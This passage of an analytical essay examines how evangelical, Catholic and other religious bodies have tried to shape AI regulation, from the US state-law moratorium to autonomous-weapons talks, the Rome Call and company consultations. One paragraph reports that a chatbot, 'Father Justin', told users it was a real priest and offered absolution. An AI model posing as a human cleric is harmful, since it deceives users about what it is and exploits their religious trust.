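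The Future of Life Institute, a secular organisation that campaigns about catastrophic risks from AI, sent reporters the evangelical leaders' letter to Trump. Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, saw this as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. The secular campaigners already had a policy to propose and press contacts, and the ministers brought access to a president who did not listen to AI safety groups.

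In June 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents dozens of denominations, joined other faith leaders in asking Congress to drop a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives had passed it as part of a budget bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The association argued that people, unlike machines, are made in the image of God and that technology must serve that dignity. It objected especially to a version that would have made states give up their AI rules to get federal money for broadband.

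That same month, committee chairmen of the US Catholic bishops' conference sent Congress principles for AI policy, on subjects from family life and work to war. Twenty religious leaders wrote about AI weapons, the subject on which Catholic teaching is strictest, in April 2026.

When Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, another coalition wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 24 November 2025. Its signers included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the founder of the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel, two leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and more than a dozen rabbis. No official of the Catholic bishops' conference or the Southern Baptists' policy arm signed. The signers supported a strong federal framework to protect children, families and workers, and said they did not want to halt progress. The coalition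 was much broader than the one that opposed embryo research, but it asked for much less, defending the right of states to pass laws, most of which other people had written.

### Who defeated the moratorium?

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out of the budget bill. The senators were less united than that margin suggests. Two days earlier Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Ted Cruz, the measure's main sponsor, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and performers. Child-safety groups and populist conservatives attacked the exemptions as too weak. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and once the moratorium was clearly going to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it.

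Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws before passing its own online protections for children and privacy. Her state had passed a law to stop AI companies from copying musicians' voices. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, as had 40 state attorneys general from both parties, who would have lost powers under it. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, campaigned against it on his daily programme.

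All of these opponents had reasons that did not depend on the churches, and they were closer to the senator whose change of mind decided the outcome. The faith leaders were at most a minor partner. They made it easier for a conservative to vote no, but the moratorium would very probably have failed without them.

Public opinion was on their side too. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* reports that 55% of 763 people who voted in 2024 opposed the moratorium, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. In November, 57% opposed putting preemption in the defence bill and 19% supported it, according to the institute's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025). The institute, a conservative research group, campaigns against preemption, and few people had heard of the moratorium before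 its pollsters described it, but a three-to-one margin is hard to attribute to wording alone.

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again threatening to withhold some of the states' broadband money. Religious conservatives had been on the winning side in Congress, but the president acted against them. They had won the stem-cell dispute despite losing votes in both chambers, because the president agreed with them.

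### Religious reasons and populist ones

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and an evangelical, attacks AI in religious terms. In a September 2025 speech to a conference of national conservatives, he accused the industry of pursuing transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, and contrasted this with a Christian view of the human person. But his bills address concerns that people can share without accepting his theology, and he has introduced two with Democrats. One, with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, would keep AI companions away from minors. The other, with Dick Durbin of Illinois, would let people sue AI developers much as they sue the makers of defective products.

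Bannon, a Catholic, also condemns transhumanism, but he talks at least as much about lost jobs and the power of a few technology companies. The Institute for Family Studies worries about chatbots replacing friends, spouses and parents, a concern shared by many religious people and many secular parents. These politicians and campaigners would probably want the same laws on child safety, layoffs and monopoly if they lost their faith. Religion may explain why they care so much, but they make few demands that their secular allies do not already make.

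The institute has tried to show Republicans that these views win votes. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) published a brief on AI regulation that January. Its survey covered 6,200 voters, 71% of whom had a negative view of how AI will affect society, according to The Washington Stand's *As AI ‘Nudify’ Apps Proliferate* (2026). The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo and Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. It also reports that Trump voters in Republican states would oppose Republican candidates who want to speed AI up. That last finding deserves some caution, because people often tell pollsters that an issue will decide their vote and then vote for their usual party.

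Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. No religious group has comparable money to spend on AI. Trump also sides with the industry. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

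But the industry is divided. Ortutay and Sanders also report that leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. If Congress acts, their warnings will probably influence it more than a pastor's, because they know what the models can do and would lose money by slowing down. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. As with reproductive cloning, a restriction with that much expert and public support might pass regardless of what churches did.

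### Peter Thiel's argument about the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir, has tried to use Christian belief to oppose regulation. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and newspapers published leaked passages. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before Christ returns.

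Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could cause a catastrophe. He argues that frightened people will demand safety, and that only a worldwide authority could guarantee it, because a dangerous technology can be developed in any country. That authority would have to watch everyone to stop research everywhere, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. In his view, this would be the kind of world tyranny that Christians associate with the Antichrist. He concludes that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world, and he has named the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the type of person he means.

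The weakest step in Thiel's argument is from global rules to a global tyrant. Since 1970 most countries have accepted limits on nuclear weapons under a treaty, with international inspectors to check compliance, and this has not led to a world government. Thiel could answer that AI is harder to inspect than uranium, so enforcement would have to be far more intrusive. That is a reasonable worry about how to design a treaty, but it doesn't make every proposal for regulation a step towards tyranny. His argument also gives no reason to oppose rules within one country, such as those American states have passed.

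Biblical scholars can object that the word "antichrist" appears in the Bible only in the letters of John, where it describes many people who deny Christ. Thiel also relies on a passage in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians about an unnamed power that restrains evil until the end. Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian whose work Thiel has drawn on, has long warned that a power which restrains evil by force can become the evil it is meant to restrain. When Thiel took his lectures to Rome in March 2026, Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's adviser on AI, responded with an essay that treated Thiel's thought as an American heresy.

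There is little sign that Thiel has changed ordinary believers' views on AI. In a Marquette poll six months after his San Francisco lectures, born-again Protestants were still the religious group most likely to say that AI is bad for society. His audience is mainly investors, engineers and officials, and he may have more influence by giving some of them a Christian reason to resist regulation they already disliked.

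### What could the government cheaply restrict?

Bush could slow embryo research by withholding federal grants because many scientists in the field depended on them. But private investors and customers pay for the most advanced AI models, so ending federal grants would mainly hurt university researchers, including some who study how to make AI safe.

The government also buys AI and could refuse systems that fail some standard. This would be easy to adopt, since officials routinely write conditions into contracts. But federal contracts are a small part of the leading companies' business, and the officials who buy AI for the military usually want fewer limits on how they use it.

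Licensing would be much stronger, because a company would need an agency's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Congress would have to create that agency, staff it with people who could earn far more in the industry, and accept that some American models would be released later or not at all. Trump cites these drawbacks when he talks about China. Like Weldon's cloning ban, a licensing law would block work that many people expect to benefit from.

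Liability costs the government far less. Legislators would allow injured people to sue, and courts, insurers and the companies' own lawyers would do most of the remaining work. It also fits the Catholic and evangelical teaching that humans must answer for what their machines do. Its weakness is that companies pay damages only after somebody has been hurt. A company might treat lawsuits over chatbots as a cost of business, and no court could compensate the victims of a very large catastrophe.

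Several states have denied AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws burden almost no one and don't restrict what companies can build. Religious teaching supports them, but it doesn't seem to have produced them. Legislators in these states denied personhood to animals and natural features such as bodies of water in the same bills, which suggests they were mostly worried about environmentalists who want courts to recognise the rights of nature. Many Utah legislators are Latter-day Saints, but their church did not ask for such a law in its AI principles.

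Local governments have a more effective power, because companies need permits to build the data centres that train and run large models. A town can refuse a permit without criminal penalties or help from Congress, though it gives up some tax revenue and construction work. By April 2026, projects in DeForest and Menomonie, Wisconsin, had been cancelled or postponed because of public opposition, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. A developer refused by one town may build in another, so local opposition would have to spread widely before it limited AI as a whole. Churches could help to spread it, since nearly every town has one, but residents who fight data centres usually talk about electricity bills, water and noise.

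## Religious influence on treaties, parliaments and AI companies

American churches have to work through politicians in office. Elsewhere, some religious bodies have a formal role of their own. The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, negotiates alongside states, and Church of England bishops sit in Parliament. Some of the largest technology companies have also signed a Vatican pledge.

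### Autonomous weapons

The Holy See belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which governments have restricted landmines and banned blinding lasers. Members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. This gives the Holy See the same formal power to block proposals as the United States or Russia, but that power does little to help it get the new rule it wants.

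Campaigners rather than Vatican diplomats put autonomous weapons on the agenda. Human Rights Watch published a report on the weapons in November 2012, and a coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, followed in 2013. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, dates the Holy See's first public statement to 14 November 2013, one day before the convention's members agreed to hold talks. Twenty governments had already debated the issue at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. Wareham coordinated the campaign and had reason to stress its role, but the dates support her account. At the first meeting, in May 2014, the Holy See was one of only five states to call for a ban, along with Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan.

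The Holy See's main contribution was an early form of its argument that machines lack moral judgment. Mauri explains in *The Holy See’s Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Holy See objected even to a machine that obeyed every law of war. Many critics objected instead that machines could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, a problem that better technology might solve. The Holy See's envoy, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, told the 2014 meeting that decisions over life and death need compassion and insight, which nobody can program. A paper the following year added that a soldier who sees an enemy suffer may hold fire, or break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit.

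In 2016 the Holy See defined human control of a weapon. Its definition requires that an operator be able to call off a particular attack, know well everything the weapon might do, and use it only in a limited and familiar environment. A human supervisor is therefore not enough if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene. This partly closes the loophole for an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds.

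At the 2014 meeting, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the opposite case, arguing that well-designed robots could save civilian lives by behaving more ethically than human soldiers. Machines feel no mercy, but they also feel no rage or fear. Mauri also identifies a legal weakness: no law requires a soldier to spare a legitimate target, so a machine that never spares one breaks no rule. Mauri's remedy is the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people under "the laws of humanity" and the demands of public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. The Holy See made a similar appeal to public conscience in August 2024. But governments disagree about what conscience requires, and the clause doesn't specify who decides.

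Support for new rules grew substantially. Mauri counts 30 states that wanted a prohibition by October 2019. By May 2026, 130 supported a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), though some of them would regulate the weapons without banning them all. It is hard to credit the Holy See with much of this growth. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) describes how Caribbean, Latin American and West African governments organised their own regional calls for a treaty. A joint paper on the talks from Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) listed 44 supporters, which did not include the Holy See.

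Vatican diplomats have also asked repeatedly for a moratorium on AI weapons while states negotiate, but the states building them have ignored the requests. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, asked for one at the United Nations in September 2023, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). Vatican diplomats renewed the request under Pope Leo in February 2026, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

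In November 2026 the convention's members met to decide what to do next. The Holy See again proposed a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons in a paper submitted to the meeting. It asked for a ban on those that "target human beings" or could be expected to cause accidental casualties, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and for a binding treaty to regulate the rest. It also revived a 2021 proposal for an international AI organisation, according to INFOVATICANA's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). Apart from the moratorium and the organisation, these proposals are close to what the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the traditional guardian of the law of war, had wanted for years.

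The members agreed that experts should spend two years drafting rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States, Britain and Russia had resisted regulation at earlier talks, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

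The outcome would almost certainly have been the same without the Holy See. Most governments, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General already wanted a treaty, and the military powers that objected were not going to change their plans because of the pope. In the dispute over cloning, the United States sided with the Holy See, and the United Nations still produced only a non-binding declaration.

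The Holy See could matter more if supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons gave up on consensus. In 2007 and 2008, it belonged to a small group of states, led by Norway, that organised a treaty against cluster munitions outside the convention. More than 100 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have the numbers to try the same approach. According to Owuamanam, the UN General Assembly backed resolutions on the subject by 166 votes to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The Holy See would then bring experience to writing a ban, although the ban would not bind the countries most likely to use the weapons.

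### Papal appeals to governments

Pope Francis also wanted rules for civilian AI. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he urged governments to adopt a binding treaty on developing and using AI "in its many forms". The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, had been drafting such a treaty since 2022, with the Holy See among the outside participants. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It excludes national defence and gives governments wide discretion over how to apply it to private companies. It is the closest treaty to what Francis requested, but drafting was well advanced before he asked.

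In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, and asked its leaders to ban autonomous weapons. In their final communiqué, the leaders instead encouraged states to endorse non-binding commitments on the responsible use of military AI.

Leo has continued these appeals and found more scientific allies. In July 2026 the Vatican promoted a declaration by Nobel laureates, AI specialists and former heads of government. They proposed a treaty to keep AI out of the command and launch of nuclear weapons unless humans have effective oversight, according to INFOVATICANA's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional* (2026). The American and Chinese presidents had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty would make that promise legally binding, but the signatories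 in Rome could not commit any nuclear power to one.

In an address to the International Catholic Legislators Network on 21 August 2026, Pope Leo called on its members to establish oversight of AI so that it serves the common good (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life*). Either a licensing agency or a voluntary code would satisfy that request, so it gave the legislators little guidance on how to vote.

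Leo has also allied with the Future of Life Institute, the secular group that had circulated the evangelical ministers' letter to Trump. On 30 October 2026, the institute and the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, held a meeting on AI at the Vatican. The participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the institute's chairman Max Tegmark and members of Leo's commission on AI, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. The commission brings together several Vatican departments but has no authority over governments or companies.

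Leo told the meeting that AI's future is not predetermined and that people must sometimes reject particular uses. He opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood because victims of harm would face "a faceless entity". He said a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose effects nobody can foresee or control (Constantin, 2026, *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*). He also urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards banning autonomous weapons.

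Leo said it was "most urgent" to create international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and ways to challenge decisions and compensate people for harm, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). This demand is more useful than another list of principles because it concerns enforcement. But it falls short of what the Future of Life Institute wants. The institute organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Leo's five main points did not include one.

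As with the letter to Trump, the institute supplies the proposals and its religious partner can get them heard. The alliance has so far produced meetings and speeches, though it might deserve some of the credit if governments created an international AI agency.

### The Rome Call

The Vatican's main agreement with companies is the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life signed it on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government minister. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

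The Academy then recruited other faiths. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in January 2023, including the Abu Dhabi Peace Forum, led by the scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah, and a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The technology company Cisco and the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, joined in April 2024. That July, leaders of Asian religions, including Buddhists, Hindus and Sikhs, signed in Hiroshima, which the organisers chose because a powerful technology, the atomic bomb, had devastated the city.

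So many religions rarely agree on a text about technology, but the Rome Call's principles were easy for companies to accept. Microsoft had published six principles in 2018 that match them almost one for one: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Signing the Rome Call therefore added little to what Microsoft had already promised its customers.

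The Rome Call has no inspectors, required audits or penalties, so a signatory that breaks a principle loses only, perhaps, some reputation. Its effect on products therefore has to be judged by what signatories did afterwards. Facial recognition is a good test because the Rome Call singles it out as a technology that needs regulation. In June 2020, a little over three months after signing, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress regulated it.

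Amazon, which had not signed the Rome Call, suspended police use of its facial recognition software in the same week. All three companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which explain their decisions better than the Rome Call does. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft employees had also protested. The company relied on its terms of service, which, unlike the Rome Call, it could enforce against a customer.

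Critics say the Rome Call gives companies moral credit for promises that require no sacrifice, a practice often called ethics washing. A photograph with a Vatican archbishop may reassure customers and legislators who would otherwise want a law. Defenders reply that the Church cannot influence engineers it refuses to meet, and that a public signature gives employees, journalists and customers a promise to quote when a company misbehaves. They also point out that the Rome Call supports regulation, so signing it is not an argument against a law.

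Six years is long enough to add a requirement that signatories publish evidence of what they have changed, even though the defenders are right that a weak pledge can lead to a stronger one. Without that requirement, outsiders cannot tell whether a company takes the principles seriously or signed for publicity.

### Bishops in the House of Lords

In Britain, 26 Church of England bishops sit by right in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. They can speak, propose amendments, serve on committees and vote. No American church has a similar position. But the bishops' influence is limited because they make up about 3% of the chamber, they do not vote as a party, and most are busy in their dioceses on any given day.

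Of the bishops in the House of Lords, Steven Croft did the most on AI. As Bishop of Oxford, he was one of 13 members of a Lords committee that published a long report on AI in April 2018. The committee proposed five principles, one of which was that AI should never have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. It also asked the government to bring its unusually narrow definition of autonomous weapons into line with other countries' definitions, but the Ministry of Defence declined. Croft later joined the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government advisory body, so ministers plainly valued his advice. However, neither the committee nor the centre could make rules for companies.

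A 2025 dispute over AI and copyright shows the limits of the whole chamber's power. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the Lords, wanted AI companies to have to disclose the copyrighted works they had trained on. The Lords added versions of this requirement to a government data bill several times, voting for it by 272 to 125 on 12 May and by 289 to 118 a week later. Each majority was more than five times the number of bishops, so the amendment would have passed even if every bishop had opposed it.

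The elected House of Commons removed the requirement each time. The Lords eventually gave way, and the bill became law in June 2025. It requires the government to publish reports on the subject but does not require companies to disclose their training data.

The Commons can usually pass a bill without the Lords' consent in the next parliamentary session, but only if the bill started in the Commons. The data bill had started in the Lords, so the government could not have used this power to save it. The Lords can delay an ordinary bill from the Commons for about a year, and a bill that deals only with taxes or spending for a month. Delay can be useful near an election or when a government is short of time. It is more useful for blocking a bill that loosens rules on AI than for passing one that tightens them, because a restriction cannot become law without the Commons' agreement. Like other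 campaigners, a bishop who wants to restrict AI must persuade ministers or a majority of elected members.

### Advice to companies

Religious leaders have also approached the companies directly. Since 2016, the Minerva Dialogues have brought technology executives and scientists to Rome for private conversations with Catholic officials. When Francis spoke to the participants in March 2023, he praised AI's potential but warned against letting algorithms decide how society treats a person, because they leave no room for mercy or the hope that someone will change. AI and Faith, a network based in Seattle, connects technologists with scholars from several religions. Such groups can explain a tradition to an engineer unfamiliar with it. They have no votes or regulatory powers, and because the Rome meetings are private, outsiders cannot trace a company's decision to those conversations.

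In 2026 AI companies began to seek advice from religious leaders. In late March Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, invited about 15 Christian leaders to its headquarters for two days to discuss Claude's moral behaviour. Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI later joined leaders of several faiths at a New York roundtable about a proposed "Faith-AI Covenant". Executives now acknowledge that laboratories alone cannot answer moral questions about AI, according to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026).

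These consultations could change how AI products behave. A model's developers decide how it responds to a grieving widow or a teenager who has lost her faith, and a chaplain may know more than they do about helping such people. A small change in training would reach millions of users without legislation. But the company chooses whom to invite and which advice to follow. It is also asking how Claude should behave while assuming that it should keep building more powerful versions.

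Religious groups and AI companies can support the same limits for different reasons, as they did in a dispute between Anthropic and the US military. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. The company refused to permit their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and a group of Catholic moral theologians later supported it in a court brief. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence. The Holy See would object even to a perfectly reliable autonomous weapon. Anthropic had set its limits before the theologians filed their brief, so religious support may have strengthened its case but did not create the restriction.

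Churches also have commercial reasons to stay friendly with the AI industry, since they buy AI and increasingly make it. Magisterium AI, a chatbot from the Catholic technology firm Longbeard, answers questions using a library of Church documents. Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches, has published a test of how well models support human flourishing, including faith. Such organisations want better, cheaper models, and a strict licensing law could give them less choice.

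Religious customers can sometimes change a product quickly. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot that appeared as a priest called Father Justin. It told users it was a real priest and offered one of them absolution. Catholics complained, and within days the group made Father Justin a layman. The complaints worked because the users and the makers both believed that only an ordained human can absolve sins. A general AI company doesn't share that belief, and Catholics are a small part of its market.

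This access may turn potential opponents into advisers. Someone who hopes to be invited back may soften a public criticism, and a company can mention its consultations when legislators ask whether it acts responsibly. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of Leo's encyclical in May 2026. Yet access does not seem to have silenced the Vatican, since the encyclical was harsher about the industry than earlier Vatican teaching, even after a decade of private meetings and six years of the Rome Call. The Vatican more likely advises companies instead of campaigning to stop them because it has never taught that building AI is wrong.

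Religious bodies that chose confrontation have not obviously done better. In 2019 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, an order of Catholic nuns in New York State, used their Amazon shares to propose that the company stop selling facial recognition to governments unless its board found that the technology did not threaten civil rights. The proposal won 2.4% of the vote.
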